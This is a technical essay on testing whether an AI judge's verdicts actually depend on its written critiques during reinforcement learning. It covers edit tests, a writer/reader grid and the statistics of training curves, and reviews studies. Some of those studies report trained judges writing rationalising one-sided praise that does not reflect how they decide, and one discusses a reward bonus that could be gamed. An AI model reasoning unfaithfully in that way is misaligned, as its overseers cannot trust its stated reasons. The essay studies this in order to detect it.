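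Using hints avoids most of this selection. The experimenter tells the judge that B is better, collects its critique, and places that critique after the original prompt, which has no hint. Macar and colleagues tested a similar transplant on 40 exam questions for which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" had made a wrong answer more likely. They chose reasoning that did not mention the hint and added it, one sentence at a time, to a prompt without the hint. As they added sentences, the model became more likely to give the hinted answer, usually in small steps.

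In those experiments, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often in hinted text than in ordinary text, so a hinted critique may sound more certain. Late in training, the judge may also not follow the hint, or may write a weak argument for B. It seems best to use hinted critiques on one fixed set of comparisons for the main curve, and to compare them with sampled critiques wherever both exist. The share of comparisons with a usable opposing critique is also worth reporting, because if it is small, the rate comes from an unusual group of comparisons.

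### When ignoring a critique is good judgement

A judge comparing pens should disregard a critique about a booking fee, so a low rate of following foreign critiques is not a fault. A judge that followed 70% of its own opposing critiques and 10% of foreign ones would be reading carefully, and its gap of 60 points would reflect that. In the invented example, the foreign rate's fall from 55% to 28% might be an improvement, but the judge also stopped following most of its own critiques, which is a problem.

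*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest evidence on judges that reject supplied text. The researchers asked 13 judges to mark an answer correct only if it matched a reference answer in the prompt, then replaced some references with wrong ones. A random swap used the same type of name, taken from the answer to another question. When the original reference was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, for example, the random swap was Joyce John II, who never played football, and a plausible swap was another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the judges each lost on science questions, the dataset with the largest drops for most models.

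| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The drop was especially large when the answer matched the swapped reference, so judges were rejecting answers they should have accepted. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the judges' own knowledge. The judges could follow a reference, but many overrode one they thought was wrong. When the swapped reference agreed with what the judge already believed, the drop almost disappeared.

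Lee and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure, because the instructions made the reference authoritative. A critique has no such authority, so a judge that overrides a bad one may be judging correctly. The results still suggest that similarity between donor and recipient will strongly affect the foreign rate. If donors become less similar to their recipients at later checkpoints, the gap can widen for that reason alone. An experimenter could include both near and distant donors, since a judge that reads the critique should follow one from a near donor more often.

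Letting the judge continue writing may matter most when the donor critique comes from a very different comparison. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason before grading, its accuracy drop on science questions grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points with randomly swapped references but shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible ones. Two of the other three datasets showed the same pattern, while on PopQA reasoning reduced both drops. Reasoning evidently let the model reject references that made no sense.

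Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) faced a related ambiguity with legal reasoning in *Cited but Not Consulted*. They kept the facts of a case the same but replaced the statute or precedent a model had named with an unrelated one. Across seven models, the verdict changed in at most 21.7% of cases on one benchmark and in 43.3% to 50.0% on another. Low rates suggest the named authority did not determine the verdict. But an unrelated statute doesn't imply the opposite verdict, so a model that kept its answer might have relied on the facts.

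Labels can help resolve the ambiguity for a judge. When the direct verdict is wrong, the judge's own opposing critique argues for the right response, and a good judge should often follow it. When the direct verdict is right, the opposing critique argues for the wrong response, and the judge should resist it. If the late judge's 30% rate averages 65% where the direct verdict was wrong and 20% where it was right, the judge has become selective. If the rate is about 30% in both groups, the judge resists its critiques whether or not they would have helped.

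### Deciding from the notes alone

When a critique is inserted into a comparison, the judge can still use the responses to reach its verdict. Removing the responses shows how much the critique alone could determine that verdict. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 1,500 comparisons in both orders. In one call, the judge listed the strengths, errors and evidence in each answer but was told not to say which was better. A second call saw only those notes and had to choose A, B or a tie. Singh compared this with a single call in which the judge wrote out evidence and criteria but could still see the answers.

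| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, answers visible | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Agreement with people, notes only | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Increase in verdicts that changed with order | 9.5 points | 8.0 points |

The notes evidently contained most of what the judges needed, even without naming a winner. The loss of 4 to 6 points suggests that the notes also left something out, and that a judge that can see the answers can make up for it. Singh cautions that the procedure changed several things at once, including adding a call and removing the answers, so the loss can't be attributed to any one of them. The loss is also in agreement with people, whereas an experimenter studying dependence would check how often the notes-only verdict matches the judge's own full verdict.

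Tapwal and colleagues tried a similar procedure and had better results by a different measure. Their judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, wrote notes on each criterion and were then meant to score two summaries from those notes alone. The judges first saw false labels for the summaries' origins, then the true ones. After the switch, 76% to 85% of their rankings changed under the ordinary prompt, compared with 5% to 22% when they wrote notes. But the published prompt for scoring from notes still includes the document and both summaries, so the judges could have used those instead. With the notes, the judges also declared far more ties between near-equivalent summaries, which may explain some of the stability. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

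It would be useful to add a notes-only condition to the transplant at each checkpoint, where the judge sees the critique without the responses. If the critique alone usually leads the judge to its original verdict but rarely changes the direct verdict when the responses are present, the critique is informative and the judge overrides it. If the critique alone does not lead the judge to any particular verdict, it gave the judge little to follow.

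### The pairing version

A small gap between the judge's own critiques and foreign ones can have two causes. The judge's verdict may not depend on whether the critique fits the comparison, or its critiques may have become so general that a foreign one fits just as well. "Response B is clearer and more complete" fits thousands of comparisons. Rewarding only the verdict allows such general critiques and may encourage them. A judge with the right verdicts would earn full reward even if it wrote one stock text whenever it chose A and another whenever it chose B.

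The pairing test measures this directly. The reader, a person or a fixed model, sees a comparison, its verdict and, for example, five critiques, and picks the critique written for that comparison. All five must favour the same label. Most critiques reveal the verdict, so if the labels differed, the reader could find the right critique without using any specific detail. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judges, annotators could tell the verdict from 87% of the reasons that judges had given for wrong verdicts.

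Topic words can also show which comparison a critique came from. A critique that mentions pens belongs to the comparison about pens, even if the rest of it is generic. Donors with the same prompt but different responses would remove this clue. If each prompt has only one pair of responses, the experimenter can mask names and numbers, although this also removes some real detail. Running the test with and without masking gives a range of results.

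A little algebra translates the reader's accuracy into a share of generic critiques. Let g be the share that would fit any comparison with the same verdict, and assume that the reader always recognises a specific critique as belonging or not belonging. If the real critique is specific, the reader finds it. If it is generic, the reader rules out the specific ones and guesses among the generic ones that remain. The expected accuracy is

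1 − g + [1 − (1 − g)^k] / k.

With five critiques, accuracy is 93% when a fifth of all critiques are generic, 69% when half are and 40% when four fifths are. These figures are upper limits for a given share of generic critiques, g, because real readers make mistakes. Testing the reader on critiques that people wrote with specific details in mind would show how far its accuracy falls below the limits.

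A detail can identify a critique without being a good reason for the verdict. The rating prompt in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* gives credit for a specific error, omission or strength that separates the two answers, but not for general praise or remarks on formatting. Applying the same criteria to the critiques that the reader matched correctly would show whether the reader recognised them by their reasons or by something superficial, such as a comment on a bulleted list.

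The pairing result helps explain the late gap of 2 points in the invented example. If the reader still finds the right critique 90% of the time, the critiques contain specific content and the judge is making little use of it. If its accuracy has fallen to 30%, we would expect a small gap even from a judge that follows its critiques closely.

A judge's verdicts can depend on its critiques even when those critiques are interchangeable between comparisons. For example, a judge might write one stock text whenever it favors A and another whenever it favors B, and follow an opposing critique 80% of the time, whether that critique was written for the same comparison or a different one. Its verdicts would depend heavily on the text, much as Kumar and Talukdar's classifier depended on the form of its explanations, but a user who read the critique would learn only which response the judge was about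 to choose.

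## From test results to training curves

Running the tests at every checkpoint produces a table of flip rates. The experimenter has to plot these rates as curves, then work out how much of each curve's movement comes from other things that training changes, such as the judge's accuracy or the length of its critiques.

### One curve for each test

Each test needs its own curve of content contrast against training step. Thinner lines in the same plot should show the two flip rates used to compute the contrast.

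| Test | Flip rate with | Minus flip rate with |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Second half deleted, first half replaced by filler | Second half deleted, first half kept |
| Injected errors | A sentence reworded to include a decisive error | The same sentence reworded correctly |
| Transplant | The judge's own critique opposing its direct verdict | A foreign critique opposing its direct verdict |

For the transplant, a flip means a verdict that differs from the direct verdict. A fourth curve should show how often the judge's ordinary verdict differs from its direct verdict. This curve helps explain the other three curves, but it is not a content contrast because it has no control edit.

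It is tempting to average the contrasts into one dependence score. In this invented run, the average doesn't move:

| Content contrast, in points | Step 0 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 20 | 4 |
| Injected errors | 20 | 30 |
| Transplant | 20 | 26 |
| Average | 20 | 20 |

By step 400, the first half of the critique does little to produce the original verdict, but a false statement misleads the judge more often than before. These results are compatible because, as Jia and Mu explain, early answering tests whether a model needs its reasoning, while error injection tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model does next. The judge in the table probably doesn't need much of its critique but is vulnerable to mistakes in it, and a flat line at 20 would hide both facts.

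Real tests can disagree just as sharply. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) studies models that reason in internal numerical states instead of text. In one trained model with about a billion parameters, replacing all of these states with their averages changed 0.4% of answers, replacing them with random noise changed 1.4%, and replacing them with zeros changed 36.9%. Reporting only the mean of the three results, 13%, would hide this disagreement.

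Jin and colleagues also followed 41 problems on which a smaller model, at both epoch 15 and epoch 48, correctly changed its answer when they edited the problem. On the edited versions, replacing the model's internal reasoning states with noise lowered its margin by a median of 1.93 at epoch 15 but only 0.13 at epoch 48. The model still responded to the edits at epoch 48, but its answers were much less sensitive to the noise.

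### The writer and reader grid

An ordinary comparison between step 0 and step 400 combines two changes, because the later judge writes different critiques and also uses them differently. If its critiques have become vague, they might have little effect even on the original judge's verdicts. The later judge might also disregard the detailed critiques it used to write, if it has learned to judge the responses directly.

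To separate the two, the experimenter has each checkpoint read the other's critiques. The checkpoint that wrote a critique is the writer, and the checkpoint that gives a verdict after reading it is the reader. For injected errors, the procedure is:

1. Have both checkpoints write a critique of every comparison.
2. Have the fixed editing model make a reworded version and a version with an error from each critique.
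3. Place every version in each reader's own turn, after the same prompt and responses, and collect its verdict.
4. Count flips from the verdict that the same reader gives after the same writer's unedited critique.

Let D(writer, reader) be the resulting content contrast. An invented case gives four values:

| | Read by step 0 | Read by step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by step 0 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Written by step 400 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

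An ordinary curve contains only D(0,0) = 0.30 and D(400,400) = 0.10, a fall of 0.20. Changing the writer first and then the reader attributes 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16 of the fall to the critiques and 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04 to the reader. Changing the reader first attributes 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08 to the reader and 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12 to the critiques. Neither order is more correct than the other, so the natural solution is to average them:

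writer part = ½ [D(0,0) − D(400,0) + D(0,400) − D(400,400)] = ½ (0.16 + 0.12) = 0.14

reader part = ½ [D(0,0) − D(0,400) + D(400,0) − D(400,400)] = ½ (0.08 + 0.04) = 0.06

The two parts always add up to the whole fall. Here 70% of it comes from changed critiques, so a developer who wanted to restore the dependence might start with how the judge writes. It also helps to report the range across the two orders, which is 0.12 to 0.16 for the critiques, because a wide range would mean that the effect of the new critiques depends heavily on which judge reads them, and the average alone would be misleading.

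A full grid for nine checkpoints has 81 cells. A smaller design pairs each checkpoint only with itself and its immediate neighbors, which takes nine cells on the diagonal and 16 beside it. The experimenter splits the change at each step into a writer part and a reader part, then adds up each part over the run. The two sums still add up to the total fall, though the split may differ somewhat from one based on the first and last checkpoints alone.

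#### Unfamiliar text

A reader may respond differently to another checkpoint's critiques because they are unfamiliar. The control edit removes part of this problem, because the reworded critique comes from the same writer. But if unfamiliar text makes the reader less responsive to any argument, the contrast will shrink. In the invented grid, D(400,0) might be low because the late judge's style is unfamiliar to the early judge.

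Reinforcement learning can change the style of a model's reasoning a lot. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters often planned its answers as a fixed sequence of sections before this training. Afterwards, it more often went back and revised earlier parts of its plan.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) includes a check of how predictable a trained model's reasoning is to its base model. The researchers fed the reasoning to the base model one token at a time and recorded where the base model would have chosen a different token. They also measured the base model's perplexity on the reasoning, which is low when the text is predictable to the model. An experimenter could take these measurements for every cell of the grid, then recalculate the parts using only comparisons where the other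 checkpoint's critique is about as predictable to the reader as the reader's own. If the writer part stays near 0.14, unfamiliar style is an unlikely explanation. Pairing neighbouring checkpoints also helps, since their styles should be similar.

#### Existing grids

No published study appears to have filled in such a grid for a judge. The nearest example is *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025). Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained a model to predict what share of people would choose each of two gambles, then swapped reasoning between the original model and the trained one. They conclude, partly from this swap, that training improved the reasoning and that better reasoning improved the predictions. They measured prediction error, which can show that one model's text is more useful than another's. Measuring dependence would also require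 editing the text in each cell and comparing the result with that of a control edit.

In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted conflicting reasoning into agents at successive checkpoints. Their curves don't separate the effect of changes in the reasoning from the effect of changes in the model that reads it.

### Accuracy and verdict bias

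A judge that always picks the first response gives the same verdict with and without a critique. Its critiques have no effect, but this agreement is no evidence that it can judge the responses directly. If training removes this bias, agreement between the two verdicts may fall even though the judge has become better at reading the responses.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found an extreme version of this problem. They repeated the comparison that Lanham and colleagues used across model sizes, which counts how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. A Pythia model with 70 million parameters looked almost entirely independent of its reasoning on AQuA algebra questions because it mostly picked the same letter. It gave the same answer on 99.6% of the questions, but its accuracy was only 25%, close to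 guessing. When the options appeared in a different order with and without reasoning, its answers matched on just 24% of questions.

Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing:

normalised agreement = S / N

S is the share of questions the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. N is the share on which the model, answering without reasoning, picks the same letter after the researchers shuffle the options. For a model that always picks A, S and N are both 1, so the normalised value is 1. A model that recognises the right option picks that option's new letter after the shuffle, which lowers N and raises the normalised value.

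The correction greatly reduced the scores of the smallest Pythia models. In the Llama 2 family, agreement still rose with model size, as Lanham and colleagues had found for their larger models. But across models and tasks, accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the normalised score, compared with 2.5% in the original score. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a measure so closely related to accuracy is very informative about faithfulness, and they reject the idea that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful.

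The correlation can be interpreted in several ways. Lanham and colleagues would expect some of it, because a more capable model can answer more questions without reasoning. Bentham and colleagues suggest that such a model may hold the information from the reasoning steps in its weights, so removing the steps would not change its answer even when they describe how the model reaches it. Some of the correlation may also come from dividing by N. A capable model has a low N because it follows the right option, so the division raises its score. Other measures may not correlate with accuracy this closely. Han, Lee and Do, who inserted misleading reasoning instead of removing reasoning, conclude that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning.

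The arithmetic is a bigger problem for a judge with two verdicts. If N is the share of comparisons where the judge picks the same position after the responses swap places, an unbiased and perfectly consistent judge has an N of zero, and the formula fails because it divides by N. Shuffling the responses at random instead leaves half the pairs in their original order, so N becomes 0.5 plus half that share. Suppose a judge's direct verdict stays in the same position after 40% of swaps early in training and 10% late, while S remains at 0.80. N falls from 0.70 to 0.55, and the normalised score rises from 1.14 to 1.45, although the judge agrees with its direct verdict as often as before.

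For a judge, it seems better to correct for the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa does this:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected from how often each kind of verdict favours the first response. If both kinds favour it 70% of the time, e is 0.58, and an agreement of 0.80 gives a κ of 0.52. Without this bias, e is 0.50 and the same agreement gives a κ of 0.60. The experimenter should show the κ curve next to the uncorrected one.

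Kappa corrects for verdict bias but not for the agreement that higher accuracy alone produces. Jin and colleagues account for accuracy by measuring how often the model follows an edit on problems it originally got right. They also report the rate over all problems, because the first rate can change when the set of problems the model gets right changes. A judge's training curves need both rates, plus a third for comparisons the judge gets right at every checkpoint.

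### Critique length

Critiques often get longer during reinforcement learning, but not always steadily. The outputs of Zhu and colleagues' model grew during the first pass through the training data, then settled between 500 and 650 tokens. A single injected error makes up less of a longer critique, so the contrast may fall even if the judge still treats critiques of a given length the same way.

Weighting both checkpoints by the early mix of critique lengths shows whether a change in length explains a fall in the overall contrast. Suppose the contrast is 30 points for critiques under 200 tokens and 10 points for longer ones, both early and late in training. If short critiques make up 80% of the total early on and 20% later, the overall contrast falls from 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 points to 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points. With the early mix applied to both checkpoints, the contrast is 26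 points each time, so the whole fall comes from the change in length.

The uncorrected curve still matters because, if longer critiques make each sentence less important, a person who reads one sentence learns less about the verdict than before. It is best to show both the corrected and uncorrected curves. Judges may also write more about hard comparisons, so it is best to weight by length within each difficulty group.

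*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) provides a simple method for matching donor and recipient critiques by length. The researchers sorted 128 reasoning traces into ten groups by length, then replaced each trace with traces for five other problems from the same group. The original answer became less probable on average for every model they tested. Matching this way prevents a difference in length from causing the drop at any one checkpoint. It doesn't correct for all critiques becoming longer during training, which still requires the weighting above.

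### Verdict margins

A more decisive judge's verdicts are harder to flip. Suppose an edit lowers the margin by 2 at every checkpoint. It reverses a verdict with a margin of 1.5 but not one with a margin of 5. If margins grow during training, the flip rate falls even though the edit moves the margin as far as before.

Plotting the change in margin avoids this problem, but that change can grow even when every verdict stays the same. For example, training might multiply every margin by three, including the margins after an edit. An edit that used to move the margin from 1.5 to −0.5 would then move it from 4.5 to −1.5, so the change would grow from 2 to 6.

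Dividing the average shift by the average size of the unedited margins removes this change of scale. In the example, the ratio is 1.33 at both checkpoints (2/1.5 and 6/4.5). The ratio should use averages over many comparisons because dividing by a single margin near zero would give an enormous value. The flip rate, the average shift and the ratio are all worth plotting because none of them is enough on its own.

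Plain probabilities are less useful than margins here. Mendi and Bent found that their model gave its chosen action a probability near 1 whether its reasoning was present, absent or corrupted, so changes in probability were almost always near zero. The difference between probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 is still visible in the margins, which are 6.9 and 11.5.

### Comparisons that can flip

An edit can flip one verdict more often than another because it pushes the model in one direction. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, where a model decided whether to speak or stay silent, nearly all changes after an edit were towards speaking. Decisions to speak therefore rarely flipped, while decisions to stay silent flipped much more often. This was not evidence that reasoning mattered more for silence. Similarly, if disrupting a critique pushes a judge towards the first response, only verdicts for the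 second response can flip. The judge's flip rate will then fall if it chooses the second response less often as training goes on. Plotting a separate curve for each original verdict would reveal this.

The set of usable comparisons can also change between checkpoints. Jin and colleagues avoided this by fixing their set before looking at any model. They could make a suitable edit to 405 of 500 test problems and used the resulting 405 pairs at every checkpoint. An experimenter who edits critiques can't fully do this because the critiques themselves change between checkpoints. The closest equivalent is to limit the curve to comparisons with a valid edit at every checkpoint.

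It is also a mistake to follow only the comparisons that flipped at step 0, because their flip rate can fall even if the judge has not changed. Suppose every comparison has an independent 30% chance of flipping at each checkpoint. The selected group then has a flip rate of 100% at step 0 and about 30% at step 400. Jin and colleagues chose their groups by how a model responded to edited problems and then measured something else, its response to noise. An experimenter who wants to group comparisons and track them by the same measure needs separate samples for each purpose.

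### Uncertainty within one run

Suppose the flip rate falls from 0.30 to 0.20 on 500 comparisons. If the two checkpoints had used separate sets of 500, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.30 × 0.70/500 + 0.20 × 0.80/500) = √0.00074 ≈ 0.027.

A 95% interval for the fall is then about 0.10 ± 0.053, or 5 to 15 points.

The checkpoints actually share their comparisons, so a paired calculation is more appropriate. Let b be the share that flips only at the early checkpoint and c the share that flips only at the late one. The fall is b − c, and its standard error is

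√([b + c − (b − c)²] / n).

If 12% of comparisons flip at both checkpoints, then 18% flip only at the early one (b = 0.18) and 8% only at the late one (c = 0.08), and the standard error is 0.022. The standard error shrinks as more of the same comparisons flip at both checkpoints. McNemar's test also uses the comparisons that flip at only one checkpoint. Of these 130, 90 flip early and 40 late, whereas about 65 of each would be expected if the flip rate had not changed. A split this uneven would be very unlikely by chance. Mendi and Bent used the exact form of this test to compare shortened reasoning with filler on the same examples, and an experimenter can use it to compare an injected error with its reworded control.

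A change in the content contrast involves four flip rates, so the bootstrap is easier than a formula:

1. Draw 500 comparisons at random from the original 500, allowing repeats.
2. For each one drawn, keep all of its results together, including both response orders, every edit and every checkpoint.
3. Recalculate the whole curve.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the values at each point, and of the change between the first and last checkpoints.

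Treating the two response orders as separate comparisons usually makes the intervals too narrow. If several comparisons share a prompt, the experimenter should draw prompts rather than individual comparisons and keep each prompt's comparisons together.

The same procedure works for the writer and reader grid, though its parts can be hard to measure precisely. Suppose the control edit flips 6% of verdicts in each cell of the invented grid. If we treat all the flip rates as independent, 500 comparisons give each part a standard error of about 0.022. The writer part is then 0.14 ± 0.04, and the reader part is 0.06 ± 0.04, which is only just distinguishable from zero.

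With several tests and nine checkpoints, some pair of points will probably show a large fall by chance. The experimenter should decide in advance which change to test, such as the one from step 0 to the final checkpoint, and treat any others as exploratory.

### Uncertainty between runs

All of these intervals describe one trained judge, so they can support the claim that its contrast fell, but not that verdict-only reward tends to lower it. Another run with the same reward and a different random seed will sample different critiques and reinforce different habits. Mendi and Bent saw a content contrast change sign between runs with the same reward, so they treat the training run as the unit of evidence when they compare rewards.

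Suppose three runs show falls of 20, 12 and 4 points. The mean is 12, the standard deviation is 8 and the standard error is 8/√3 = 4.6. With only three runs, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side of the mean, from −8 to 32 points. Testing 5,000 comparisons instead of 500 would make each run's estimate more precise but would hardly narrow this interval if most of the variation comes from training. Six runs with the same mean and standard deviation would give an interval of about 4 to 20 points.

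Runs that start from the same model also share their measurement at step 0. If that measurement is 3 points too high, the measured fall in every run will be about 3 points too large, and adding runs won't correct this. Collecting extra critiques and verdict samples at step 0 helps reduce this error. A claim about judges in general would also need runs from different starting models.

### A template for reporting the curves

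A report could include a table like this one for each run, with a column for every checkpoint. The numbers are invented, and the ranges are rough 95% intervals for 500 comparisons.

| | Step 0 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, direct verdict / after critique | 75% / 85% | 90% / 92% |
| Direct verdict differs from verdict after critique | 32% | 16% |
| Verdicts for the first response | 58% | 52% |
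| Median critique length | 210 tokens | 310 tokens |
| Median size of margin | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Noise floor | 5% | 2% |
| Missing verdicts | 1% | 2% |
| Comparisons with a valid edit | 560 of 620 | 530 of 620 |
| Truncation: filler / first half kept | 36% / 20% | 25% / 19% |
| Truncation contrast | 16 (11 to 21) | 6 (1 to 11) |
| Errors: injected / reworded | 36% / 6% | 16% / 6% |
| Error contrast | 30 (25 to 35) | 10 (6 to 14) |
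| Transplant: own / foreign | 70% / 55% | 30% / 28% |
| Transplant contrast | 15 (9 to 21) | 2 (−4 to 8) |

The 500 comparisons here are those with a valid edit at both checkpoints. Below the table, the report should give:

- the writer and reader parts of each fall, with intervals and the values from both orders of substitution
- the curves by difficulty, by whether the direct verdict agrees with the ordinary one, and weighted to the step 0 mix of critique lengths
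- the flip rate, average margin shift and ratio for each edit
- the starting model, training reward, number of runs and seeds
- the prompt, decoding settings, editing model and method of reading verdicts
- the change that the experimenter chose in advance to test

The plots should show each run as its own line, with the mean drawn on top. Releasing the individual verdicts also helps, because other researchers can't redo a paired test or choose a different set of comparisons with only the flip rates.

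## What published training runs show

No published study appears to have run these tests on a judge during reinforcement learning, so the evidence is indirect. Two studies from 2026 examined the critiques of judges before and after training that rewarded only their verdicts. These studies show directly how critiques change, but neither edited a critique to see whether the verdict changed. A few other studies tested models before and after training by removing or replacing their reasoning, but the models performed other tasks, so the results only suggest what might happen to a judge's dependence on its critiques.

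### Critiques under a verdict-only reward

Wang and colleagues measured the average share of people's reasons for a preference that also appeared in a judge's critique. They took comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their preferences, had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, and kept comparisons with three to seven points. Annotators wrote similar points for another 207 comparisons of creative writing. The judge had to list its reasons, most important first, before giving a verdict, and another model matched these reasons to the human points. Each reason could match only one point, so a broad remark couldn't count several times.

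They then used GRPO to train judges from two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters. They rewarded one version only for its verdicts. For the other, they multiplied the verdict reward by a measure of how well the judge's reasons matched the human ones.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
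| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

Verdict-only training lowered the score by 16% on HelpSteer3, which also supplied the training data, and by 30% on creative writing.

The two versions earned almost the same reward for right verdicts throughout training, but the score for reasons fell steadily in the verdict-only run and ended about 24% below the other run's. This decline would be easy to miss from the verdict reward alone. The 24% is the gap between the two runs at the end of training, not the verdict-only judge's drop from its own starting point.

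To find out how the critiques had changed, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 check each reason for seven flaws. One-sided praise, in which a reason praises one response without comparing it to the other, changed most, rising from 17.76% of reasons before training to 61.97% after verdict-only training. Remarks about only format, length or tone also became much more common, as did claims that nobody could check against the responses. In the judge trained on both verdicts and reasons, one-sided praise made up only 0.05% of reasons.

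The researchers suggest that the verdict-only judge often decides on the winner first and then praises it. That may be right, but a judge that drifts into praising one response and then bases its verdict on that praise would produce the same text. Only editing the critique could distinguish the two cases, for example by replacing it with one that praises the other response.

The results help in planning such a test. A critique like "Response B is more detailed" contains no specific claim for an injected error to contradict, so the share of comparisons with a valid edit would probably fall in a run like this one. A reader would also find it harder to match critiques to their comparisons. If the content contrast fell too, I would expect much of the drop to come from how the judge writes, which can be checked with the writer and reader grid.

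A small experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing whether verdicts depend on critiques. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons and ignored the verdict, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Those verdicts must have come at least partly from something other than the critiques before them. The result shows that training can cause such contradictions, but the paper doesn't report how often they occurred, and the reward was the opposite of one based only on the verdict.

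#### A larger effect in the larger judge

*R-Align* counts how many right verdicts come with an unsound critique. In its example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers a sympathetic response to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic one uses a bulleted list. To find such cases, the researchers had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference critique for each comparison and check whether the judge's critique identified the same decisive points.

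They trained judges from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B using PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward based only on the verdict. For three benchmarks, the table shows the share of correct verdicts that had unsound critiques.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
| 8B, after training | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
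| 14B, before training | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| 14B, after training | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |

The share rose by 7 to 9 points on every benchmark for the 14B judge. For the 8B judge, it rose on some benchmarks and fell on others, by about 2 points at most.

These shares cover only right verdicts, so they could rise merely because the judge starts to get harder comparisons right. That doesn't explain the 14B result, because the 14B judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, from 87.9% to 88.1%, while the share of all comparisons with both a right verdict and a sound critique fell from 70.2% to 62.5%. The 8B judge's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 82.7% to 89.2%. Of those 6.5 points, 3.7 came with sound critiques and 2.8 without.

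The comparison appears to rest on one trained judge of each size, and another run could have given different results, so it doesn't establish that larger judges lose more. The levels are also hard to interpret, because a critique that gives a good reason other than Gemini's counts as unsound. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest rates of any model tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%, but it was compared with references it had written itself. The change during training is more trustworthy than the level because the references stayed the same.

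*R-Align* also gives evidence that the soundness of these critiques matters for training. Qwen3-14B and another judge, RRM-32B, had nearly equal accuracy on all three benchmarks, but RRM-32B's critiques were unsound far more often. On HelpSteer3, for example, 59.0% of its correct verdicts had unsound critiques. The researchers used each judge to train a policy from Qwen3-8B. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy's average score on outside benchmarks improved under Qwen3-14B and fell sharply under RRM-32B.

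Bad critiques therefore predicted bad rewards, at least for this pair of judges. But the verdicts may not depend on the critiques, since a bias toward bulleted lists could affect both.

### A dependence test before and after GRPO

The closest causal evidence comes from Mendi and Bent, whose model, Qwen3-8B, decides whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Like a judge, it writes out its reasoning before choosing between two options. Speaking is the right choice at about 13% of decision points, for example when the group needs a fact corrected.

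Before any training, keeping only the first half of the reasoning changed 27.7% of decisions and filler changed 40.3%, a content contrast of 12.6 points.

They then trained the model with GRPO for 150 iterations, taking eight samples per prompt. In three runs, a right decision earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0. Three other runs used a reward that also encouraged dependence:

r = 1[decision correct] · (1 + 0.3 · dep)

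Here dep is 1 if shortening the reasoning changes the decision, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision with a dep of 1 therefore earned 1.3 instead of 1. The table gives the content contrast, in points, after each run.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| Correctness and dependence | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

Training with only the second seed would have led to the conclusion that rewarding correctness alone destroys dependence and that the bonus preserves it. With only the third seed, the bonus would have looked harmful. The 95% interval for the mean runs from −20 to 26 points for correctness only and from about 3 to 14 points with the bonus. Both include the starting value of 12.6.

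All six runs ended below that starting value. This could be a real decline, or the shared starting measurement may have been too high. Its reported p-value, 7 × 10⁻⁸, implies a standard error of roughly 2.3 points, so the true starting contrast could be as low as 8. Two runs ended at 11. Mendi and Bent don't claim a decline, and I think that is right given six runs.

The negative contrast is odd because it means the first half of the model's own reasoning changed more decisions than filler did. Perhaps the model tended to begin its reasoning in that run with the case for the action it eventually rejected, as a judge might begin a critique with the weaker response's merits. The separate flip rates might have helped explain this, but the paper gives them only for the model before training.

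#### Why the bonus may have failed

The bonus didn't raise the contrast above its starting value. Mendi and Bent point out that it rewarded any change of decision after truncation, including changes caused by interrupting the reasoning. A model could earn the bonus if its decision depended on having some text present, whatever the text contained. The filler control was used only in the evaluation, not in the reward.

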